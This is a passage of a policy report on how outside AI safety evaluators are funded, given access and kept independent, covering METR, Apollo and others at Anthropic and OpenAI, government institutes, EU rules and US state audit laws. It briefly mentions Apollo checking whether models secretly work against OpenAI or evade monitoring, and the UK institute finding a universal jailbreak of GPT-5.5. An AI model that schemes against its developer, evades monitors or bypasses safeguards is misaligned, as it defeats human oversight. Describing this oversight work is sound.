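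METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is decent evidence that METR doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a finding that could delay a profitable launch, because the two still agreed on the conclusion that mattered most to customers.

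### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November and called it a first phase. It chose four organisations, each with a set scope. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

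Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and METR also has six people at Anthropic. Apollo's team is to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work secretly against OpenAI, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Fixed claims let readers see exactly what Apollo examined. But a problem such as poor protection of model weights would fall outside all four, even if an Apollo researcher noticed it.

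Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in its favour, but the owners of any start-up may hope to sell it, and an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has much more money at stake than its fee.

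OpenAI lets Apollo's assessors speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a safety problem would then have to let the company know about the conversation, and some would probably stay quiet.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or passing on gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse without cause.

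OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the older contracts, which required written approval, but OpenAI still has more control over Apollo's reports than Anthropic has over METR's.

METR takes no payment for its work at either company. OpenAI promises to give Apollo the tools and computing power its tests require. Its policy of offering cash or credits also covers Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Free computing power for a test is hard to object to, because an evaluator can't buy time on an unreleased model from anyone else, but credits the evaluator can spend on other research are closer to income.

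### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and several safety researchers think OpenAI hasn't provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Without interviews, an evaluator given a list of approved documents may not know what has been left out.

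OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both accounts could be accurate. An evaluator who can inspect unreleased models and training data has deep access, but still has less than an employee if they need permission to talk to most of the staff. On the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, though it may in a later phase.

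Mowshowitz reaches a similar view, though he welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors OpenAI chose. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he fears that the company is retreating to the easier promise. OpenAI has plausibly met the accord. This shows how a weak shared commitment can undermine a company's own stronger one, by giving it an easier standard to measure itself against.

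### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity. They stand to gain from better terms for evaluators, but most of the conditions would benefit the public too.

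| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, do no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on findings | METR takes no fee; Accenture does other significant business with Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers is a doubtful case |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Partly: three evaluators, but only METR has deep access | Yes: four, all working on how models behave and how to monitor them |
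| Evaluators publish freely, apart from limited redactions | Largely for METR; SecureBio needs approval | Partly: OpenAI must confirm what employees say |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and keep their funding after bad news | METR's donors protect its budget, but its access rests on agreement | The same for METR; less clear for assessors that accept OpenAI's money |
| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | Nearly: architecture and legal advice are off limits | No |

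Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to meeting the conditions than any of OpenAI's arrangements, but Anthropic has given those terms to only one organisation. If METR's six staff at Anthropic make a mistake, it could go unnoticed because nobody else sees as much. OpenAI has a better spread of evaluators, so Apollo and METR might catch each other's errors there where their subjects overlap.

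The signatories object to rewards that depend on the findings and to other significant business between evaluator and company, but they don't rule out payment by the company under examination. Anthropic could meet those objections by hiring a firm that sells it nothing else and doesn't build its own services on Claude. But the signatories also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which an ordinary contract with one company doesn't offer. They also want evaluators to speak directly to the company's board, which would let an evaluator report a serious fault there before deciding whether to tell the public.

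### Access as a form of payment

A hypothetical nonprofit takes no fee but has a desk at one AI company. Each year, donors give it $6 million because of this access, and it gets free tokens worth $2 million. If the company shut it out for three years, it would lose $24 million, as much as if it had lost a client paying $8 million a year.

Suppose the nonprofit then finds something that embarrasses the company. If it publishes, there is a 25% chance that the company will shut it out, for an expected loss of $6 million. Publishing also attracts $4 million in new donations. On these figures, publishing costs the nonprofit an expected $2 million, even though the company never paid it anything. If its contract guaranteed three years of access whatever it found, publishing would leave it $4 million better off.

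Few people at such a nonprofit would bury a grave danger for $2 million. The pressure is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to pursue an awkward question or how strongly to word a doubtful result. An evaluator may think it can do more good by staying inside the company than by insisting on one harsh sentence, and sometimes it will be right. Because giving in can feel responsible, this pressure is harder to resist than a bribe.

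Anthropic may also promote evaluators to a higher tier. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Anthropic has good reason to start with a narrow project and extend trust gradually, but SecureBio stands to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, and Anthropic also decides whether SecureBio may publish it. An outside body could decide on promotions instead, or Anthropic could state the criteria for promotion in advance.

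The companies also depend on the evaluators. Few organisations can do this work credibly, and a company that expelled METR shortly before selling shares to the public would have to explain itself to investors. That gives METR more bargaining power than a small, unknown auditor would have. A person familiar with the talks told NDTV that Anthropic became more open in its negotiations over publication, though the scarcity of evaluators is only one possible reason. METR would lose bargaining power if the company could easily replace it with a more agreeable evaluator, so evaluators have a common interest in refusing terms worse than those the Forum's signatories set out.

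Several changes would make access less like a fee paid to the evaluator. The company could grant access for a fixed period and be required to publish its reasons if it ended that access early. The evaluator could pay for its own use of models already on sale, which METR can probably afford since its recent fundraising. It could also seek donations for its work in general, so that its income wouldn't fall if one company denied it access.

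Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would solve only part of this problem. If a fund, rather than Anthropic, paid Accenture's evaluators, they could lose Anthropic's approval without losing their wages. But Anthropic would still decide whether they could enter the building, unless the fund made access a condition or the law required it. Accenture would also still sell services that depend on Claude.

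### Companies that keep evaluators out

As with audits, a company that admits no evaluators can still use METR's published methods and benefit from any general rise in trust. It may also avoid a strict law if the evaluators' work at Anthropic and OpenAI persuades Congress that none is needed. NDTV reports that AI companies are presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing down.

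Donors pay for METR's work, so by keeping evaluators out, these companies would mostly protect secrets, save staff time and avoid embarrassment. Suppose one of six companies admits evaluators. It loses the equivalent of 5 through leaks, distraction and bad publicity, but trust in AI rises by an amount worth 2 to each company. To break even, it needs to gain another 3 from customers, investors or recruits who prefer a company that is open to inspection. The other five gain 2 each without admitting evaluators.

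That extra 3 may not arrive if the evaluators find something bad. After METR's November assessment, newspapers reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive called for a slowdown. A rival that had sped up just as much but let in no evaluators would have avoided that coverage. Customers who respond to such news by switching to a company without outside evaluators punish openness, and the company they switch to may be more dangerous. The companies with the worst news therefore have the most reason to keep evaluators out, unless customers and governments treat refusing them as a bad sign.

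Free riding has limits. A company that doesn't admit embedded evaluators has no findings from them to show a court or a government buyer. It may also find it harder to hire researchers who care about safety. Evaluators' findings can also lead to laws that bind every company. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents across the industry. If legislators respond to evidence from inside two companies by requiring inspections at all of them, the others will only have delayed their own inspections.

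## Taxes and levies: government testing institutes and the European AI Office

The standard way to fund a public good is to make everyone pay for it. Councils pay for street lighting with taxes because they can't charge each passer-by. In the earlier example of five developers, a thorough audit cost 30, raised the developers' combined profits by 20 and saved people outside the industry 30, but neither a single developer nor a club of them would buy it. A government could charge each developer the 4 it would gain from the audit and pay the remaining 10 from general taxation. No developer would lose money, and the public would pay 10 for protection worth 30.

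The charge on the developers is a *levy*, which every firm in an industry has to pay and which funds audits that none of them commissions. If the levy had to cover the full 30, each developer would pay 6 to gain 4 and would probably lobby against it. One could still consider the levy fair, since the developers create the risk.

Besides money, a government needs access to the models, and it needs staff who understand them. It also has to let those staff publish findings that ministers may dislike.

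### What £66 million a year buys in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Taxpayers fund it, so no developer can threaten its budget. But it isn't a regulator, and no law entitles it to examine a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

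The British institute's expertise seems to get it access that others are denied. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to American organisations and the British institute, a decision that annoyed central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere.

Transformer also describes the institute's work that April on GPT-5.5, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI gave the institute's staff access, and they first tested how well the model could hack. They concluded that it was the best in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which they estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

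They then attacked the safeguards meant to keep these abilities from the public. Within six hours they found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses its safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks they knew of. The institute couldn't properly test that version. OpenAI released the model, and the public learned about the hacking results, the jailbreak and the lack of a proper final check.

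This was much better than no test, because OpenAI learned of a serious flaw and says it fixed it. But customers had only OpenAI's word for the fix, and OpenAI was free to ignore the institute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the institute's own statement that evaluations can't yet serve as a "certification" of safety.

A developer that refuses to let the institute test its model breaks no law, but it might annoy a government that buys a lot of software and could pass stricter rules. The institute could tell the public that the model wasn't tested, but this might make the developer less likely to cooperate next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them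 to let us back in." She was talking about evaluators with company contracts, but a government institute that needs a developer's permission has the same reason to be careful.

### An American centre without a permanent head

The American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department. Its first access agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). By then the American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

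CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has filled in since (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

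The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a related plan to move three senior people there, which a White House official attributed to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

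Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A tax-funded evaluator can't lose a client, but a government that wants its country's AI companies to win may dislike bad news as much as the companies do. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change because the centre no longer publishes its findings.

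Developers face no penalty under the voluntary agreements for declining a test, but the US government can stop a product in other ways. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block non-US nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the department's letter allowing some companies to use Mythos as the start of government control over the release of such models.

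That threat may well persuade a developer to give the centre access. But export controls don't specify what results a model must achieve in a safety test, so developers can't prepare for one. The public also can't easily tell whether a decision was based on danger or politics.

Congress could give the centre firmer support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A memo described in IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes guaranteeing the centre a minimum share of existing budgets and creating a procedure for emergency access to models. The minimum would protect the centre against attempts to cut its funding, but it could still lose a director after only three months.

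### What the European AI Office can demand

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation from their developers. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

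The office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law. It may also do so to investigate a *systemic risk*, a danger from the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn.

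A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or 240 times the cost of a $5 million audit. A developer could avoid the test by no longer selling in Europe, but few would want to give up so large a market.

The European AI Office is funded by EU taxpayers and can hire the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. When the office commissions a test, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, but must by law give the evaluator access to the model. This combination is hard to find elsewhere. The arrangement's weakness may be political, because the American government strongly objects to European penalties on American technology companies, and the Commission could hesitate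 to restrict a popular model.

The office won't do most of the testing under the act, however. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many had signed it, but that Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and find another way to show that they do.

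The code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access so that they can keep looking for dangers.

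The code makes outside testing close to compulsory for signatories but creates no fund to pay for it. The developer chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them, unless the evaluators refuse fees, as METR does.

The exception for developers that find nobody qualified may be easy to use, because few people do this work. A developer that offers a low fee and little time could truthfully report that nobody qualified had applied.

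### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

For AI systems that the EU AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, Europe uses an older method. The manufacturer checks that its product meets the law, keeps the evidence and puts the CE mark on the product. For some products, an outside examiner called a *notified body* must check the product first. National authorities approve notified bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

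Companies that sell AI software for hiring, education or credit scoring can assess it themselves, so many high-risk systems will never go to a notified body. A notified body may have to examine a system that identifies people by their faces if the maker hasn't fully followed the official technical standards. Notified bodies also examine AI built into products such as medical devices when the law on those products requires it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

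The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly a notified body can fail. In 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, one of the companies that grew out of the German boiler associations, to certify its breast implants. PIP later filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use.

TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide the unapproved silicone. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French regulators exposed the fraud in March 2010, after reports of implants rupturing. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

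TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

Even without a bribe, TÜV Rheinland had little reason to look harder than the rules required, because the manufacturer paid it and the patients had no say. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years, and it forbids manufacturers to apply to several bodies at once for the same assessment, but manufacturers still choose and pay the body that assesses them. An AI auditor working at one of the lower assurance levels is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was, since it mostly sees what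 the developer shows it.

### Who would pay into a common fund, and who would choose

A common fund could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as the central pool did in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into such a fund. It estimates that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and replace each company's evaluators after a set period.

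No company has to join the plan, so it has the same weakness as the club of five developers, whose members could leave and let the others pay. Basing the charge on capital spending is also awkward, because a developer that rents its computers has little of it, while the cloud company that built the data centre has a great deal. Rotating evaluators may be difficult too. If only three organisations can test a model for deception and each stays two years, the first would return after four years away.

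Koivula and Tlaie also ask for a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference. Employees may need one as well, because even a well-funded evaluator will learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October 2026, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

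Brundage and colleagues list a levy and a regulator's fund among several possible sources of money, and think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. That board charges listed companies according to their market value and uses the money to check the work of accounting firms, which the companies still hire themselves. Inspecting AI auditors this way would cost less than paying for every audit from a shared fund, but developers could still drop auditors they disliked.

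Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool their money to pay evaluators. She wants to stop AI companies from choosing evaluators who will give them a favourable verdict, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. Joint funding would also suit audits that benefit both developers and the public. If either side cut its contribution in anger, the other's money would keep the evaluators working for a while.

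Anthropic (2026) supports government or pooled funding in a framework for lawmakers published in June. Government agencies would rate the evaluators and could then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. The framework also covers access, which a fund alone can't secure. An evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its full risk report. Under one option, an agency could block further model releases by a developer that had given its evaluator too little time or access.

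However, the framework's testing requirement is firmer than its plan for funding the tests. Developers would have to hire an evaluator within six months of the law's passing, whether or not a fund existed by then. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic's later draft bill could still let AI companies pay the evaluators' salaries. Lawmakers could easily pass the hiring requirement and postpone the fund, which would leave developers paying their own evaluators.

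### What a levy of 0.1% would raise

Suppose the leading developers together earn $100 billion a year from AI. The British institute's budget is about $80 million and the American centre's is $10 million. If independent evaluators spend another $60 million, which is a guess, the whole sector costs about $150 million a year.

| Levy on AI revenue | Total raised | Compared with the sector's present $150 million | Bill for a developer earning $40 billion | Bill for a developer earning $500 million |
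|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | One third | $20 million | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Two thirds | $40 million | $500,000 |
| 0.5% | $500 million | More than three times | $200 million | $2.5 million |

A 0.1% levy could pay for the most thorough kind of audit of six developers, at $5 million each, and for a second team to repeat a fifth of the work. That would cost $36 million and leave $64 million for designing tests and training auditors. If developers passed the whole charge on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by two cents.

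Raising the money therefore looks easier than finding qualified people to hire. If the sector employs 300 people at a total cost of $500,000 each, a 0.5% levy would pay for another 1,000, but there aren't yet that many more people qualified to do the work. A fund that tried to spend all the money in the first year would mostly bid up the salaries of the present 300 or hire people who couldn't do the work. The levy could start at 0.05% and rise on announced dates to give universities and new audit firms time to respond.

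Revenue is also an imperfect basis for a levy. A company that releases its model's weights for free may earn little from a dangerous model, and a company that puts AI into its search engine can argue for years about which income counts as AI revenue. Profit would be a worse basis, because many AI developers have made large losses while building very capable models. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee limited to 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A fixed fee for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, plus a share of revenue, would cover more of these developers.

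A levy can also give the industry influence over its examiner. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new drugs, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Every five years, the agency negotiates terms with the industry, and Congress then has to renew the arrangement. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. An AI levy would be safer if it didn't expire and didn't commit the examiner to finishing tests by a deadline.

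### Governments that leave the testing to others

British taxpayers spend about eight times as much on their institute as Americans spend on theirs, although the largest developers are mostly American. When the British institute finds a fault in an OpenAI model, the discovery protects people in Canada and Kenya too. Governments can therefore free ride on one another, as companies do. If a test costs $20 million and is worth $8 million to each of ten countries, none of them will pay for it alone, but all would gain by paying $2 million each.

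Governments have begun to share some costs. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Commission, formed a network of government institutes in 2024, and several of them announced joint tests of AI agents in 2025. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which such a network would oversee audits and could halt a model's development if the risk were unacceptable. The countries with the leading developers would have to agree, though they have the most to lose from a halt.

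Smaller countries might do better to bargain together for access to AI models. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could join California and use their economic weight to win safety commitments from the largest AI companies. A developer that earns $300 million a year in one such country may prefer to leave rather than open its models to inspection. If ten such countries made the same demand, the developer would risk losing $3 billion a year by refusing.

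## Licensed verifiers in American law

A government that can't hire enough people to test AI models could license private organisations to do it and let developers pay them. These are the IVOs that Weil would replace with insurers. Between May and September 2026, Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on independent AI audits, and a bill in Congress would create licensed verifiers nationwide. The laws differ on whether a developer must buy an audit and what it gets for passing.

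### From regulatory markets to a liability shield

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a market in which companies hire private regulators licensed by the government. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and every carmaker would have to hire one of several licensed regulators. Each regulator would choose its own methods. It might, for example, search data from the cars for signs of dangerous driving, and it could fine a client that broke its rules. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many accidents.

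Clark and Hadfield wanted a market because governments write rules slowly and can't match what companies spend on technology. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation had about $6 billion for all the sciences. A market might draw investors and engineers into regulation. Clark and Hadfield imagined an AI company's safety team leaving to start a firm that regulated the whole industry.

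Companies could switch regulators, and would compare them on cost and efficiency. Clark and Hadfield did not want regulators to compete on safety, because the licence was meant to guarantee it.

Judging a licensed regulator by its results works best when failures are common enough to count. If its clients' cars drive a billion miles a year and the limit is one serious accident per 10 million miles, the government expects at most 100. It would soon notice 200, even if nobody in the government understood the software. With catastrophic risks from AI, a strict regulator and a lenient one might both go ten years without an accident, so the government would have to judge their methods instead.

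Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the scheme voluntary. A developer that earned a licensed verifier's certificate would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its models. According to Weil, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that independent verifiers could separate the facts about AI safety from political choices. Scholl doubts this, because vaccines became a political issue even though they are safe. He adds that Fathom dropped the private regulator's power to impose meaningful penalties on a client. Under Fathom's model, a verifier can punish a developer only by withdrawing the certificate, and it then loses the developer's fees.

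### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and as a frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor has to show competence and use people who understand the safety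 of frontier models, but the audit provisions don't require it to hold a licence.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which mostly means publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. But the developer sets its own danger thresholds. If one developer promises to delay any model that helps amateurs make a known pathogen, and another promises only to "consider" a delay, an honest auditor could more easily find fault with the first, although the second may be less safe. Responsible Care and ISO/IEC 42001 have a similar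 weakness.

The law gives auditors fairly strong access rights. An auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes away will find it harder to ask a colleague whether a doubtful result makes sense.

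Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. Heavy redactions could make the report hard to check, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

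Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, and far below the European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that refused an audit would also attract bad publicity, which might worry it more than the fine.

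### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut chose a small voluntary pilot under SB 5, a law on online safety and AI enacted on 27 May 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). The Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot and may approve up to five verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot begins on 1 July 2027 (BABL AI, 2026) and lasts four years.

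A company that passes can earn a seal of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Weil reports that certification would also help the company in court but would not protect it completely. He expects companies to choose and pay their verifiers, as under the other IVO proposals.

The seal's meaning is less clear. Fathom, in an announcement that identifies House Bill 5222 as the legislation, says verifiers would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. The official analysis of SB 5 gives them the narrower purpose of checking compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A chatbot could comply with all of Connecticut's privacy rules and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

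SB 5 also contains a safe harbour for businesses that use AI, which is separate from any effect a verifier's seal has in court. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes it as voluntary and says the department approves applicants. In an earlier version of the bill, businesses that followed an approved programme would have gained some protection under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws, and a chance to correct violations.

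### What California signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, on 9 September 2026. The state Senate had given the bill final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none. The enacted version omits the bill's earlier liability shield. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but it was still pending at the time.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed verifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued a developer with a current certificate over an injury or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an amendment removed both provisions and proposed a state AI commission to designate the verifiers. The commission was in the bill by January 2026, according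 to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. Lawmakers later removed the commission too.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating verifiers, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, by 1 January 2028. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, the verifier must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any change in its funding that affects its independence.

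No developer has to hire a verifier. The law requires the agency to state prominently that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite a good audit as evidence of care. If an audit found a fault and the developer ignored it, the plaintiff could presumably use the audit to show that the developer knew.

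A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted California to know who they were. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of compliance with state AI law must be registered. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

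Lawmakers weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can seek one as soon as their work on it ends. It also forbids audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might exclude some recent employees.

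### The FRONTIER Act and California's experts

The federal FRONTIER Act would combine the Illinois duty with licensed verifiers. The largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk, and the IVOs would report to federal overseers. A bipartisan group introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, but it has not become law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote in September. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, also supports the bill.

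If Congress passes it, developers might not need a separate audit for Illinois. The state can accept compliance with a federal law instead if the federal requirements for audits and for reporting serious incidents are at least roughly as strict as its own.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful AI, and whether it should set standards for adequate audits. The group does not appear to have published its advice yet. Standards matter because Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no agreed standard exists for frontier model safety audits. Unless someone writes one, developers and the auditors they pay will largely decide what is adequate.

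| Law or bill | Who gets an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What a good result earns | Public control over auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
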